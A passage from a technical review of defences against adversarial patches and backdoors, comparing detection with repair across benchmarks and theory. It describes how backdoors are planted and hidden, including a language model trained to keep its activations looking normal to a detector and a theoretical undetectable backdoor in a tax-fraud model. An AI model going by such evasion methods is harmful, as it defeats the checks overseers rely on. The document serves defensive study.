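HiCert's certified accuracy of 82.0% is 28.6 points above PatchCURE's. But 39.6 of HiCert's points come from clean images that it both certifies and rejects. A detector that flagged every image would have a certified accuracy of 82.5%, the highest this network allows. If rejecting a clean image counts as an error, as it does in robust accuracy with detection, HiCert scores 42.4%, 11 points below PatchCURE.

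HiCert makes the accepted labels more reliable. On clean images it doesn't flag, the network is right 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the basic test. That could suit a checkpoint where staff can inspect half of all items, but few other systems could handle so many alarms.

ViP's detector scores 21.2 points higher than PatchCURE, and this lead still holds under the stricter count because ViP accepts every clean image it certifies. CertMask's claimed improvement of 13.4 points would not close the gap, even if all of it were added to PatchCURE's score. The lead is only approximate, because ViP and PatchCURE use different networks.

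That lead comes entirely from counting rejecting a patched image as a success. ViP's detection certificate doesn't guarantee a correct label for any patched image, while PatchCURE guarantees one for 53.4% of images. PatchCURE's accuracy on clean images is also 6.8 points higher, because it never rejects them.

Recovery has its own weakness, because an operator can't tell which labels the guarantee covers. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual two-mask check can never certify an input on which a patch has already fooled the network, even when the system recovers the correct label. Their method, MRCert, can certify some such inputs by using up to four masks. In a test that attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-by-16-pixel patches, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of the patched images that fooled the network, while PatchCURE certified none of them. With the larger patches in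 the table, however, MRCert certifies only 39.5% of clean images, 14 percentage points fewer than PatchCURE.

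## Backdoor attacks: detection compared with repair

A backdoor attacker has to reach the training data or the model before the attack can work, which gives the defender more chances to stop it than with an attack such as a patch on a stop sign. The patch attacks a network that nobody has tampered with, so the defender can only act once the picture arrives. Against a backdoor, the defender can search the training data for poisoned examples, test the finished model, or check each input for a trigger while the model is in use. The defender can also repair the model without first looking for a backdoor, in the hope that any backdoor in it stops working.

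Repair does for backdoors roughly what robust classification does for evasion. A repaired model still classifies every input, and if the repair worked, it labels a stop sign with a trigger on it "stop sign". However, the defender doesn't learn whether there was a backdoor or who planted it. Detection and repair overlap more for backdoors than for evasion, because a defender who finds poisoned images usually repairs the network by removing them and training it again.

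### Searching the training data

Miller and colleagues compared three ways to find poisoned images in CIFAR-10. They took 1,000 pictures of aeroplanes and brightened the same pixel in each by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a person wouldn't notice. They then labelled these pictures "bird" and added them to the 50,000 training images. A network trained on this set classified clean images about as well as one trained on the original images, but it classified most aeroplanes that had the brightened pixel as birds.

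All three methods first train a network on the poisoned data and record the activations of its last layer before the scores. The network classifies real birds by their appearance and the poisoned aeroplanes by the pixel, so the two groups should have different activations. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a category's activations vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it. Activation clustering splits each category into two groups and checks whether one of them is poisoned.

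Cluster impurity, which Miller's group developed, works as follows.

1. Sort each category's activations into clusters, using a statistical criterion to choose how many. In this test, it chose 18 clusters for the ten categories.
2. Blur every training image slightly, and classify both the original and the blurred copy.
3. For each cluster, work out the share of images whose label changes.
4. Remove any cluster where this share is above 10%.

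Blurring weakens the trigger, so the network tends to recognise the aeroplane again. A clean picture of a bird usually keeps its label.

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Poisoned images found, of 1,000 | Clean images removed, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.474 | 0.5 | 474 | 25,000 |
| Activation clustering | 0.763 | 0.040 | 763 | 2,000 |
| Cluster impurity | 0.979 | 0.003 | 979 | 150 |

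Spectral signatures did slightly worse than discarding half the images at random, which would have removed about 500 poisoned ones. The method requires a rough estimate of how many images the attacker poisoned, and it doesn't identify the affected category. Miller and colleagues avoided the need for this estimate by fixing the method's false alarm rate. They chose a rate of 0.5 because the method detected few poisoned images at lower rates.

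The researchers gave activation clustering more help. They applied it only to the "bird" category, which assumes it would raise no false alarms in the other nine, and they always removed the cluster with more poisoned images. Even so, it wrongly removed 2,000 real bird images, 40% of the total.

Miller and colleagues removed the images flagged by each detection method and retrained the network. Cluster impurity made the backdoor almost useless without reducing accuracy on clean images. Activation clustering worked fairly well against larger pixel changes, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time with the smallest ones. Spectral signatures failed to stop the attack and somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images.

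False alarms matter less when filtering training data than when screening incoming inputs, because losing 150 of 50,000 training images does no harm. Missed images matter more, because even a partly filtered training set can plant a working backdoor. At a pixel change of 0.15, activation clustering found 62% of the poisoned images, and the remaining 378 were enough to do so.

The test suits cluster impurity because blurring works well against a single bright pixel. A trigger that covers a large area would probably survive blurring better. All three methods did well against the more visible triggers from the spectral signatures paper.

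### Testing the finished model

Many people who use a network never see its training data. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) gives the example of a phone app with millions of users. A user may have the classifier and some clean images, but not the images the developer trained it on.

The detector looks for a single small change that makes the network mislabel a whole category of images. A tiny change can make a network label one picture of a cat "dog", but a single change that does this to most cats normally has to be much larger. If an attacker has planted a backdoor from "cat" to "dog" with a faint trigger, adding that trigger is a small change that works on most cats.

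For every source category *s* and target category *t*, the defender looks for the smallest such change *v*:

$$\min_v \; d(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+v)=t\big] \;\ge\; \pi$$

Here $D_s$ is the defender's set of clean images of *s*, $f$ gives the network's label, $d(v)$ is the size of the change $v$, and π is the share of images that must switch to *t*, such as 0.8. In practice, the defender starts with no change, adjusts it in small steps that make *t* more likely, and stops once a share π of the images has switched.

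Ten categories give 90 pairs. The defender computes $r = 1/d(v)$ for each pair, so that an unusually small change gives an unusually large number, and fits a curve to the values that ordinary pairs produce. If the attacker has only one target category, at most nine pairs can involve the backdoor, so the fit uses only the 81 smallest values. The defender then works out how likely it is that the largest of 90 ordinary values would be at least as large as the one observed:

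$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{90}$$

$G(r_{\max})$ is the chance that one ordinary pair has a value below $r_{\max}$. If it is 0.99, *p* is about 0.60 and there is no reason for suspicion. If it is 0.9999, *p* is about 0.009, and a defender using the common threshold of 0.05 rejects the network. The detector needs no examples of networks with backdoors. It also corrects for pairs that need only a small change because the network confuses them even without a backdoor.

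Miller and colleagues tested this detector on 25 CIFAR-10 networks with a backdoor and 25 without one. The trigger was a chessboard pattern across the whole image, too faint to see. The detector classified all 50 networks correctly. It identified both the source and target categories in 23 of the 25 attacks, and only the target in the other two.

This is an excellent result, but the test included only 25 attacked networks, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 11%. The detector also assumes the trigger is a small change, as the chessboard was. For visible triggers, such as a tennis ball in front of a chihuahua, Miller's group built a separate detector, which they demonstrate in their review on one attacked network and one clean one.

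### Checking inputs during use

Someone who has to use a suspicious network can check each input for a trigger. STRIP, a well-known method, blends the input with several clean images. The blends usually get a variety of labels if the input is clean, but a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's label. Miller and colleagues note that STRIP worked well with a clearly visible trigger but question whether it would work with fainter ones.

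Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, instead compare activations at several layers. They found that a genuine member of a category starts to resemble the rest of that category earlier in the network than an image with a trigger does.

1. Run some clean images of each category through the network, and record their average activations at each layer in its second half.
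2. Find the layer at which the clean images' similarity to their category's average increases most.
3. When a new input arrives, measure how similar its activations are to the average for its predicted category at that layer and the two before it. Add up the three results.
4. Flag the input if the total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for clean images.

Jebreel and colleagues tested this detector and several others against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images. They also turned fine-pruning, a repair method, into a detector by flagging any input that the repaired model labelled differently. The table gives averages over the six attacks.

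| Detector | CIFAR-10: detection rate | CIFAR-10: false alarm rate | GTSRB: detection rate | GTSRB: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jebreel and colleagues | 98.1% | 1.3% | 100% | 5.9% |
| Activation clustering | 96.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 12.3% |
| STRIP | 44.4% | 12.3% | 28.9% | 11.1% |
| Fine-pruning used as a detector | 96.5% | 18.6% | 78.3% | 14.8% |

Activation clustering detected nearly all the triggers on CIFAR-10 but only a quarter of them on traffic signs. The two tests used different types of network and different images, so either difference could explain the drop. The new detector did far better, but its 5.9% false alarm rate would still produce 59,000 false alarms per million clean inputs. Jebreel and colleagues also chose the limit of 2.5 because it gave a reasonable balance on both sets of images. By Miller and colleagues' standard, tuning a detector on attacks this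 way makes it partly supervised.

### Ways to repair a model

Fine-pruning is based on the assumption that a backdoor relies on neurons that clean images seldom activate. The defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons in a late layer by their average activity and removes the least active ones first. The defender stops before accuracy on clean images falls too far, then trains the network a little more on clean images.

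Xiang and colleagues doubt the assumption that a backdoor uses separate neurons, because nothing in ordinary training makes a network set them aside. Miller and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the network's design could make the network so small that any pruning would reduce accuracy. Still, in Jebreel and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning changed the label of 96.5% of the images with triggers, so as a repair it would have stopped nearly all of those attacks. It also changed the label of 18.6% of the clean images, and most of those changes were probably new mistakes.

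The defender can also fine-tune the network by training it further on clean images, without pruning. Xiang and colleagues accept that retraining on clean data would remove a backdoor, but they assume that a typical user has too few images or too little computing power to do it properly. Their detector might help because it also estimates the trigger. The defender could add the estimated trigger to clean images, keep the correct labels and train the network to ignore it. Xiang and colleagues suggest this but leave it for later work.

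Defenders who train the network themselves can change the training so that it resists poisoned data. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) relies on the tendency of networks to learn a trigger faster than they learn what the categories look like. Early in training, the defender sets aside the images with the lowest loss, since these are the most likely to contain a trigger. Later, the defender trains the network to unlearn them. Setting images aside is a form of detection, and if it picks out clean images by mistake, the network unlearns something useful.

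### A score for both defences

BackdoorBench is a public collection of networks with backdoors and a leaderboard of defences. It uses the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which combines the fall in the attack success rate with the fall in clean accuracy:

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + A - C)$$

*A* is the fall in the attack success rate, which is the share of images with triggers that get the attacker's label, and *C* is the fall in clean accuracy. If either rate rises, its fall counts as zero. A repair that lowers the attack success rate from 98% to 4% and clean accuracy from 92% to 90% has a DER of (1 + 0.94 − 0.02)/2 = 0.96. A defence that changes neither rate scores 0.5, and one that lowers clean accuracy more than the attack success rate scores less.

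*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) applies the same score, the DER, to detectors. A rejected image counts as a stopped attack if it has a trigger and as an error if it is clean. In the example, a detector that flags 95% of the images with triggers and 5% of the clean ones would reduce the attack success rate from 98% to 4.9% and clean accuracy from 92% to 87.4%, giving a DER of about 0.94.

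If a repaired network correctly labels a stop sign with a trigger, the DER counts this the same as a rejection or any wrong label other than the attacker's, so it doesn't reflect the main advantage of repair, which is recovering the correct label. The DER also weights a point of clean accuracy and a point of attack success equally, however rare attacks are. A defence that reduces attack success by 92 points and clean accuracy by 2 scores 0.95, as does one that reduces them by 100 and 10. In a million inputs with 100 attacks, the second defence stops eight more attacks but gives about 80,000 fewer correct answers.

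### Results on BackdoorBench

Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method is a detector that checks inputs while the network is in use. It tests whether the network processes a new input the same way it processes clean images that the defender trusts.

1. Make small random changes to the network's weights, over and over, while staying close to the original network.
2. After each change, record the loss on the new input and on each trusted image, treating the original network's prediction as the correct label.
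3. Measure how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted images.
4. Flag the input if the match is poor for every category.

If the network recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings, a change that makes it worse at detecting wings raises the loss on all genuine aeroplane images together. An image that the network labels "aeroplane" because of a trigger shouldn't follow the same pattern.

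Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared this detector with repair methods from the leaderboard and two other input detectors. Among the repair methods, ANP prunes neurons, and I-BAU searches for changes that fool the network and trains it to resist them. Neural Cleanse estimates a possible trigger for each category and repairs the network if one looks suspicious. TeCo, a detector, checks whether different kinds of image corruption affect the label inconsistently.

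The table gives the average DER when 5% of the training data was poisoned. The last column covers 25 combinations of attack and dataset. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Method | Type | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | Repair | 0.931 | 0.758 | 0.896 | 0.593 | 0.800 |
| I-BAU | Repair | 0.879 | 0.833 | 0.886 | 0.514 | 0.782 |
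| Neural Cleanse | Detection, then repair | 0.568 | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.832 | 0.773 |
| ABL | Resistant training | 0.551 | 0.827 | 0.491 | 0.828 | 0.669 |
| STRIP | Input detector | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| TeCo | Input detector | 0.674 | 0.772 | 0.767 | 0.832 | 0.758 |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues, one input at a time | Input detector | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues, inputs together | Input detector | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.972 |

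The new detector did best overall, followed by STRIP. The repair methods were much less consistent. On CIFAR-10, ABL scored 0.916 against one attack and 0.124 against another, and the lower score means clean accuracy fell by at least 75 points. Neural Cleanse scored exactly 0.500 against five of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, presumably because it didn't find the backdoor and left the network unchanged.

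A defender who happened to choose the best repair method for each dataset would do nearly as well as the new detector does when it checks one input at a time. The gap would be less than 0.01 on CIFAR-10, about 0.04 on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, and 0.08 on Tiny-ImageNet. In practice, the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so the detector's consistency is valuable.

However, the comparison favours the detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest DER, which requires knowing which test images have triggers, while the repair methods ran with their default settings. A detector also can't score below 0.5 this way, because a threshold that flags nothing scores 0.5. Against an attack called WaNet on CIFAR-10, STRIP and TeCo both scored 0.500, so their best threshold gave no protection. A real defender would have to set the threshold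 using clean images alone, for example by accepting a 5% false alarm rate.

The average of 0.97 comes from analysing all the test inputs together. Images with the same trigger affect the network in similar ways, so they form a group that is easier to detect. Nearly half the images in these tests had triggers. A system that receives a few attacks among a million inputs would have a much smaller group to find, and it would have to wait for a batch of inputs before answering.

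All methods did worse when the attacker poisoned less of the training data. At 0.1%, which is 50 images in CIFAR-10, the new detector's average DER was 0.63 on single inputs and 0.70 on all inputs together, compared with 0.59 for the best other method. Weaker backdoors may explain some of the drop, because no defence can score much above 0.5 if the attack rarely worked. For example, if a trigger works only 30% of the time, the highest possible DER is 0.65.

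Lyons Keenan and colleagues found problems with the benchmark. They left out the BadNets attacks because they couldn't reproduce the published success rates. They also found identical leaderboard results for some Tiny-ImageNet attacks at two different poisoning rates, which suggests a data entry error.

Their detector is also slow. It took 0.12 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, or about 33 hours for a million images, compared with 50 minutes for STRIP. They estimate that using fewer weight changes would cut the time to about 0.015 seconds per image with little loss of performance. A repair is done once and adds little or no time to processing each input.

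### Larger datasets

ANP and I-BAU did well on CIFAR-10 but barely helped on Tiny-ImageNet. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that this problem is common. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet set with its 1,000 categories.

They then ran about 3,000 experiments of their own, testing 15 defences on digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, only Metasift worked. It looks for a clean subset of the training data, and it cut the attack success rate to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. The other defences left the backdoor working, ruined the network's accuracy or failed to finish. But on CIFAR-100, networks protected by Metasift averaged less than 13% clean accuracy.

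Repair did better than detection in the CIFAR-100 tests, the opposite of the BackdoorBench result. With 5% of the data poisoned, attacks still succeeded 79.6% of the time after spectral signatures and 78.0% of the time with Scale-Up, an input detector. They succeeded 20.5% of the time with NAD, which fine-tunes the network using a cleaner copy as a guide. Clean accuracy was about the same with NAD (61.8%) as with Scale-Up (61.2%).

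Abad and colleagues' results don't show that repair is better than the best detection, because they didn't test the later detector by Lyons Keenan and colleagues. They also used every defence's default settings, including the detectors' thresholds, and accept that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. Part of the detectors' lead on BackdoorBench may therefore come from choosing the best threshold afterwards.

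Repair can also badly damage a network that has no backdoor. In the CIFAR-100 tests without any attack, networks treated with I-BAU averaged 39.6% accuracy, compared with 82.4% under the defence that interfered least. Most of the papers Abad and colleagues reviewed don't discuss this damage.

Testing each model for a backdoor before repairing it can avoid much of the damage that repair does to clean networks. Suppose one downloaded network in 100 has a backdoor. Repairing all of them damages 99 clean networks to fix one. A model-level detector that catches the backdoor and has a 5% false alarm rate would flag only about six networks for repair. But if the detector misses the backdoor, the network that has it won't be repaired.

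### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Model-level detectors miss some backdoors. Abad and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors on sets of ten poisoned networks. The detectors could find simple backdoors such as BadNets, but an attack called Narcissus evaded them. Narcissus leaves the poisoned images with their correct labels, so a person checking the labels wouldn't notice anything wrong. Abad and colleagues didn't test the Penn State detector, and its perfect score on 50 networks is little evidence of how well it would detect an attack of this kind.

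Only about 58% of the reviewed defences had been designed or tested with an adaptive attacker in mind. Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing specific about the defence, only that a person shouldn't be able to see the trigger. Miller and colleagues make the same assumption about evasion, but it may be harder to justify for backdoors, because an attacker who trains the model can test it privately against published detectors and release it only once it passes.

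Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested part of this threat by training a small language model to respond to a trigger phrase while keeping its activations looking normal to one type of activation-based detector. That detector had an AUC of 0.66 on this model, compared with 0.94 on a model with a similar backdoor and no disguise. Their own detector had an AUC of 1.00 on the disguised model.

This shows that an attacker who prepares for one kind of detector may not fool another. But the attacker in this test wasn't trying to evade Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it would work against one who was. Better testing can't settle this for every model either, because some backdoors are provably impossible to find in a reasonable amount of time.

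## Backdoors that escape detection but can be removed

The detectors in the previous section all look for a trace of the backdoor, such as odd activations or one small change that makes the model misclassify a whole category. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no test that finishes in a realistic time will find.

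To plant one of these backdoors, an attacker has to train the model or alter it afterwards. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine that the American tax authority pays a company called Eve for a model that flags fraudulent returns. The model is right about 90% of returns, so it passes any ordinary check. But every fraudulent return can be approved with a small edit, such as changing "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St." Only Eve can work out these edits, and it sells them to tax evaders.

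The 2022 proof comes in two versions. In the first, the defender can only submit inputs and look at the answers. Any model can carry this kind of backdoor, assuming that nobody can forge a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, the defender can't find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. This version doesn't hide the backdoor from a defender who reads the weights, as most people who download a model can.

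In the second version, the defender can inspect the architecture, the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. A defender who could tell the backdoored model from an honest one could also break standard post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. This has been proved only for certain methods that learn from randomly generated features. These methods are much simpler than the deep networks in the previous section.

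For those models, the second version defeats every efficient test of the finished model, including tests not yet invented. Searching the training data doesn't help either, because the data are clean. The defender can still try to remove the backdoor without finding it, or check each input as it arrives.

### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare their method of removing backdoors with hand washing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The method has two forms. Global removal produces a complete clean model. Local removal returns the answer a clean model would give for a single input, without changing the suspect model.

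In both forms, the defender first defines clean behaviour by an ideal model, or a range of them, that depends on the task and not on the suspect model. Removal is secure if its output is almost the same as the ideal model's, whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. Even a clean model can make mistakes, so secure removal doesn't guarantee a correct label for every input.

The suspect model has to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a modest number of labelled examples. The task also has to have a known simple form, and the defender usually has to assume this without checking it. Removal must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since anyone with enough data could train a new one instead.

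The central idea dates from work on self-correcting programs in the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To find *x* + *y*, you can pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then use it again to add the two results. The *u* cancels out. You then repeat this with new values of *u* and take the most common answer. An attacker who corrupts the answer to one particular sum gains almost nothing, because the program only receives randomized versions of that sum.

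Randomised smoothing, a similar-looking defence against evasion, classifies many slightly noisy copies of an input and combines the answers. According to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the 2022 paper already included a related way to remove backdoors, but only from models that satisfy a smoothness assumption. An attacker who trains the model can get round smoothing by corrupting every answer near the chosen input, which barely changes average accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying points from the whole range of inputs.

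### A linear example

Suppose a model scores applications from two numbers, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 10. The correct score is 2*a* + 3*b* + 10. The defender knows the correct rule is linear but doesn't know the coefficients. For the application (3, 4), the score should be 28, but a backdoor makes the model output 90.

1. Pick a random point, say (7, 2). The model answers 30.
2. Draw a line from (3, 4) through that point and pick a second point on it, say (5, 3). The model answers 29.
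3. Extend the trend back to (3, 4). The score fell by 1 between the first point and the second, and (3, 4) is the same distance further on, so the estimate is 28.
4. Repeat with other random points and take the median of the estimates.

If the two points *x* and *x*′ lie at distances *r* and *r*′ from the input, and *f* is the suspect model, each estimate is

$$(1-\lambda)\,f(x)+\lambda\,f(x'),\qquad \lambda=\frac{r}{r-r'}$$

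Here *r* is twice *r*′, so λ is 2 and the estimate is −30 + 2 × 29 = 28.

When choosing the second point along the line, the method is more likely to pick points further from (3, 4). An even choice would land too often near (3, 4), where the attacker may have corrupted the answers. The weighting is just strong enough that the second point, taken on its own, is also a uniformly random input. To spoil the median, the attacker would therefore have to make the model wrong on a noticeable share of all inputs, which the accuracy check would reveal. The method also skips pairs that are too close together. If the model and the linear rule are each far from the true labels on at most 1% of inputs, the proof guarantees that at most 32% of the remaining pairs are bad, too few to spoil the median.

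The method also magnifies small errors. If the model had returned 30.1 and 28.9, the estimate would have been 27.7, so two errors of 0.1 would have become an error of 0.3. This gets much worse with many input values, because random points cluster near the far end of the line, which puts the two points close together and far from the input. For *n* values, the method guarantees an answer within δ if the model is within δ/20*n* of the true label on at least 99% of inputs. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an answer accurate to within 1 unit would need a model accurate to within about 1/61,000 of a unit. An improved version, which also needs labelled examples, cuts the growth in error from order *n* to order *n*^0.9, which hardly helps with images.

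The advantage of local removal is that it needs no labelled examples and the number of queries doesn't depend on *n*, whereas learning a new linear rule takes at least on the order of *n* examples.

### Tasks that allow removal

The same method works when the correct rule is a polynomial of degree *d*. The defender queries *d* + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through them. The error can grow by a factor on the order of (*nd*²)^*d*. For a quadratic rule on 3,072 values, this factor is about 150 million.

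Global removal works for Fourier-heavy functions, a class of rules on yes-or-no inputs. Any rule on such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". A rule is Fourier-heavy if every weight is zero or at least τ in size. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs both qualify.

The defender queries the suspect model to find which parities have large weights, then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from labelled examples. A sufficiently accurate model must rely on the same parities as the correct rule, wherever its backdoor is, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result. For decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of *n*, this takes a realistic amount of time. Researchers conjecture that no efficient method can learn such rules from random examples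 alone, so removal can be easier than learning here.

The accuracy condition is hard to meet, though. With 100 inputs, τ is 0.02 for these trees, and the suspect model can be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, or about 3 in a million. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong on about 5,000 in a million.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that removing a backdoor can be as hard as learning from scratch. Suppose a coin toss determined the label of each possible input. The label of one input would then reveal nothing about any other, so querying the model on related inputs wouldn't help. If a defender could remove a backdoor with *k* labelled examples and *q* queries to the suspect model, they could do equally well without the model, using on the order of *k* + *q* labelled examples. This bound applies to defenders who can only query the model, and one who reads the weights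 might do better.

Photographs aren't labelled at random, but nobody has shown that a linear rule, a low-degree polynomial or a Fourier-heavy function comes close to labelling them correctly. The local results also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region, whereas real photographs fill a tiny, irregular part of the space of possible images. For backdoors planted by whoever trained the model, the theory supports removal over testing the model, but it doesn't yet provide a removal method for an image classifier.

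### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who examines each input as it arrives has an advantage over one who tests the model in advance, because any trigger is contained in the input being examined. Christiano and colleagues model this situation as a game.

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original yes-or-no classifier from a known family.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
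3. The attacker picks an altered classifier from the same family. It must disagree with the original on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal odds, the defender receives either the original classifier and a random input, or the altered classifier and the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole classifier they receive but never gets both versions to compare. Step 2 has to come after step 1, because otherwise the attacker could start with a classifier that already gave an odd answer on the trigger and "alter" it by making that answer normal. The defender could not tell which version came first.

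Because there are only two labels, a defender who recognises the trigger can recover the original answer by flipping the classifier's answer. Detection and correction are therefore equivalent here, much as in Gluch and Goldwasser's result for evasion.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension *d* of the family, the measure of flexibility used earlier for Rejectron. The defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a constant multiple of *d*ε, or 1/2 if that is larger. To achieve this, the defender labels a small random batch of inputs with the suspect classifier and uses the batch to predict the label of the new input. The defender repeats this with many batches and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the classifier's own answer. The batches are small enough that most contain none of the inputs whose labels the attacker changed, so the predictions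 follow the original classifier.

For the interval rules in the Rejectron example, *d* is 2. If a backdoor changes one answer in 10,000, then with enough batches of about 2,000 inputs, the false alarm rate is at most about 0.2% and the miss rate at most about 0.4%. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because the altered classifier has to contain a more unusual exception. If *d* is ten million, as it could be for a large network, the guarantee covers only backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in ten million.

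The prediction step can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study efficient defenders. If an efficient method can learn a family of functions from random examples, an efficient defender can recognise triggers for that family. The reverse is false, since they construct a family that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

Detection can be much faster than learning when the model is a decision tree. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, each further test on the path to a leaf halves the share of inputs that reach it. A change that affects very few inputs must therefore be deep in the tree. The defender runs the tree once and raises an alarm if the input reaches a deep leaf.

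Suppose the defender flags any input that lands 20 or more questions deep in a tree with at most 1,000 leaves. At most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%, of clean inputs get that far. If the trigger reached a shallower leaf in both the original and the altered tree, the two trees would disagree on at least one input in 2³⁸, or about 275 billion. If they disagree on a smaller share of inputs than that, the defender catches the backdoor at least 99.9% of the time.

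At the other extreme, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the family of all reasonably small programs. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that an attacker can scramble a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour it came from. An attacker can then hide one changed answer inside the scrambled program, and no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance at detecting it. Large networks can imitate such programs, so no efficient defence can work for every network. The proof does not show whether ordinary training ever produces such a network.

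These results favour detection for simple families of classifiers. For real backdoors, the assumption of a random trigger is a bigger problem than the simplicity of the family. A stop sign with a Post-it note isn't a random draw from ordinary photographs, because the attacker chose the note. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do the opposite, letting nature set the task and the attacker choose the input. That is closer to a real attack, but it is also why they need to know so much about the task.

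### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can only poison the training data is weaker than Eve, so detection is more likely to work. But Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions. Suppose a small magenta square appears in 1% of the images, always with the label "airliner". An attacker may have put it there, or it may be a logo that an airline stamps on its publicity photographs. The images and labels would be the same in both cases.

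Khaddaj and colleagues also assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, explain that this assumption makes detection provable, but that the method with the guarantee can take exponential time. A faster approximation works in practice but lacks the guarantee. An attacker could also try to break the assumption by planting a weaker feature.

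Esfandiari and colleagues rely on clean data instead. Their test works as follows.

1. Train one network on data known to be clean and another on the data under suspicion.
2. For a new input, list the labels that are plausible according to each network, using a statistical method called conformal prediction.
3. Raise an alarm if the two lists have no label in common.

An attack counts as effective on an input if the clean network's list excludes the attacker's label and the poisoned network's list contains only that label, so the two lists can't overlap. If the two datasets were independent clean samples and each list used a 5% threshold, the chance of no overlap would be at most 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The guarantee holds however much computing power the attacker has.

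The theorem relies heavily on its definition of an effective attack, which includes only attacks that cause the disagreement the test checks for. If the clean network already gave the attacker's label a small but non-negligible probability, an attack could work without being covered by the theorem.

The test still performed well in experiments. With 1% of the data poisoned, it missed 1.2% to 1.4% of images with a trigger on CIFAR-10, depending on the threshold, and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. On German traffic signs, it raised no false alarms but missed 1.4% to 14.3% of images with a trigger. It also caught 91% of successful attacks of a subtler kind, in which the attacker slightly alters some training images to make the network mislabel one specific unaltered image.

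The test's usefulness is limited because it needs clean data, and a defender with enough clean data to train a good network could just use that network. The test is more useful for guarding a dataset that started clean and keeps growing. Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much clean data it needs. The test doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because there the attacker controls the training and can leave the data unchanged.

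Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker can't match Eve's advantage. If the rule that defines the trigger reaches the network only through the labels of poisoned examples, the network must learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the training, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

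Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models told triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Under the other rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Accuracy on both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

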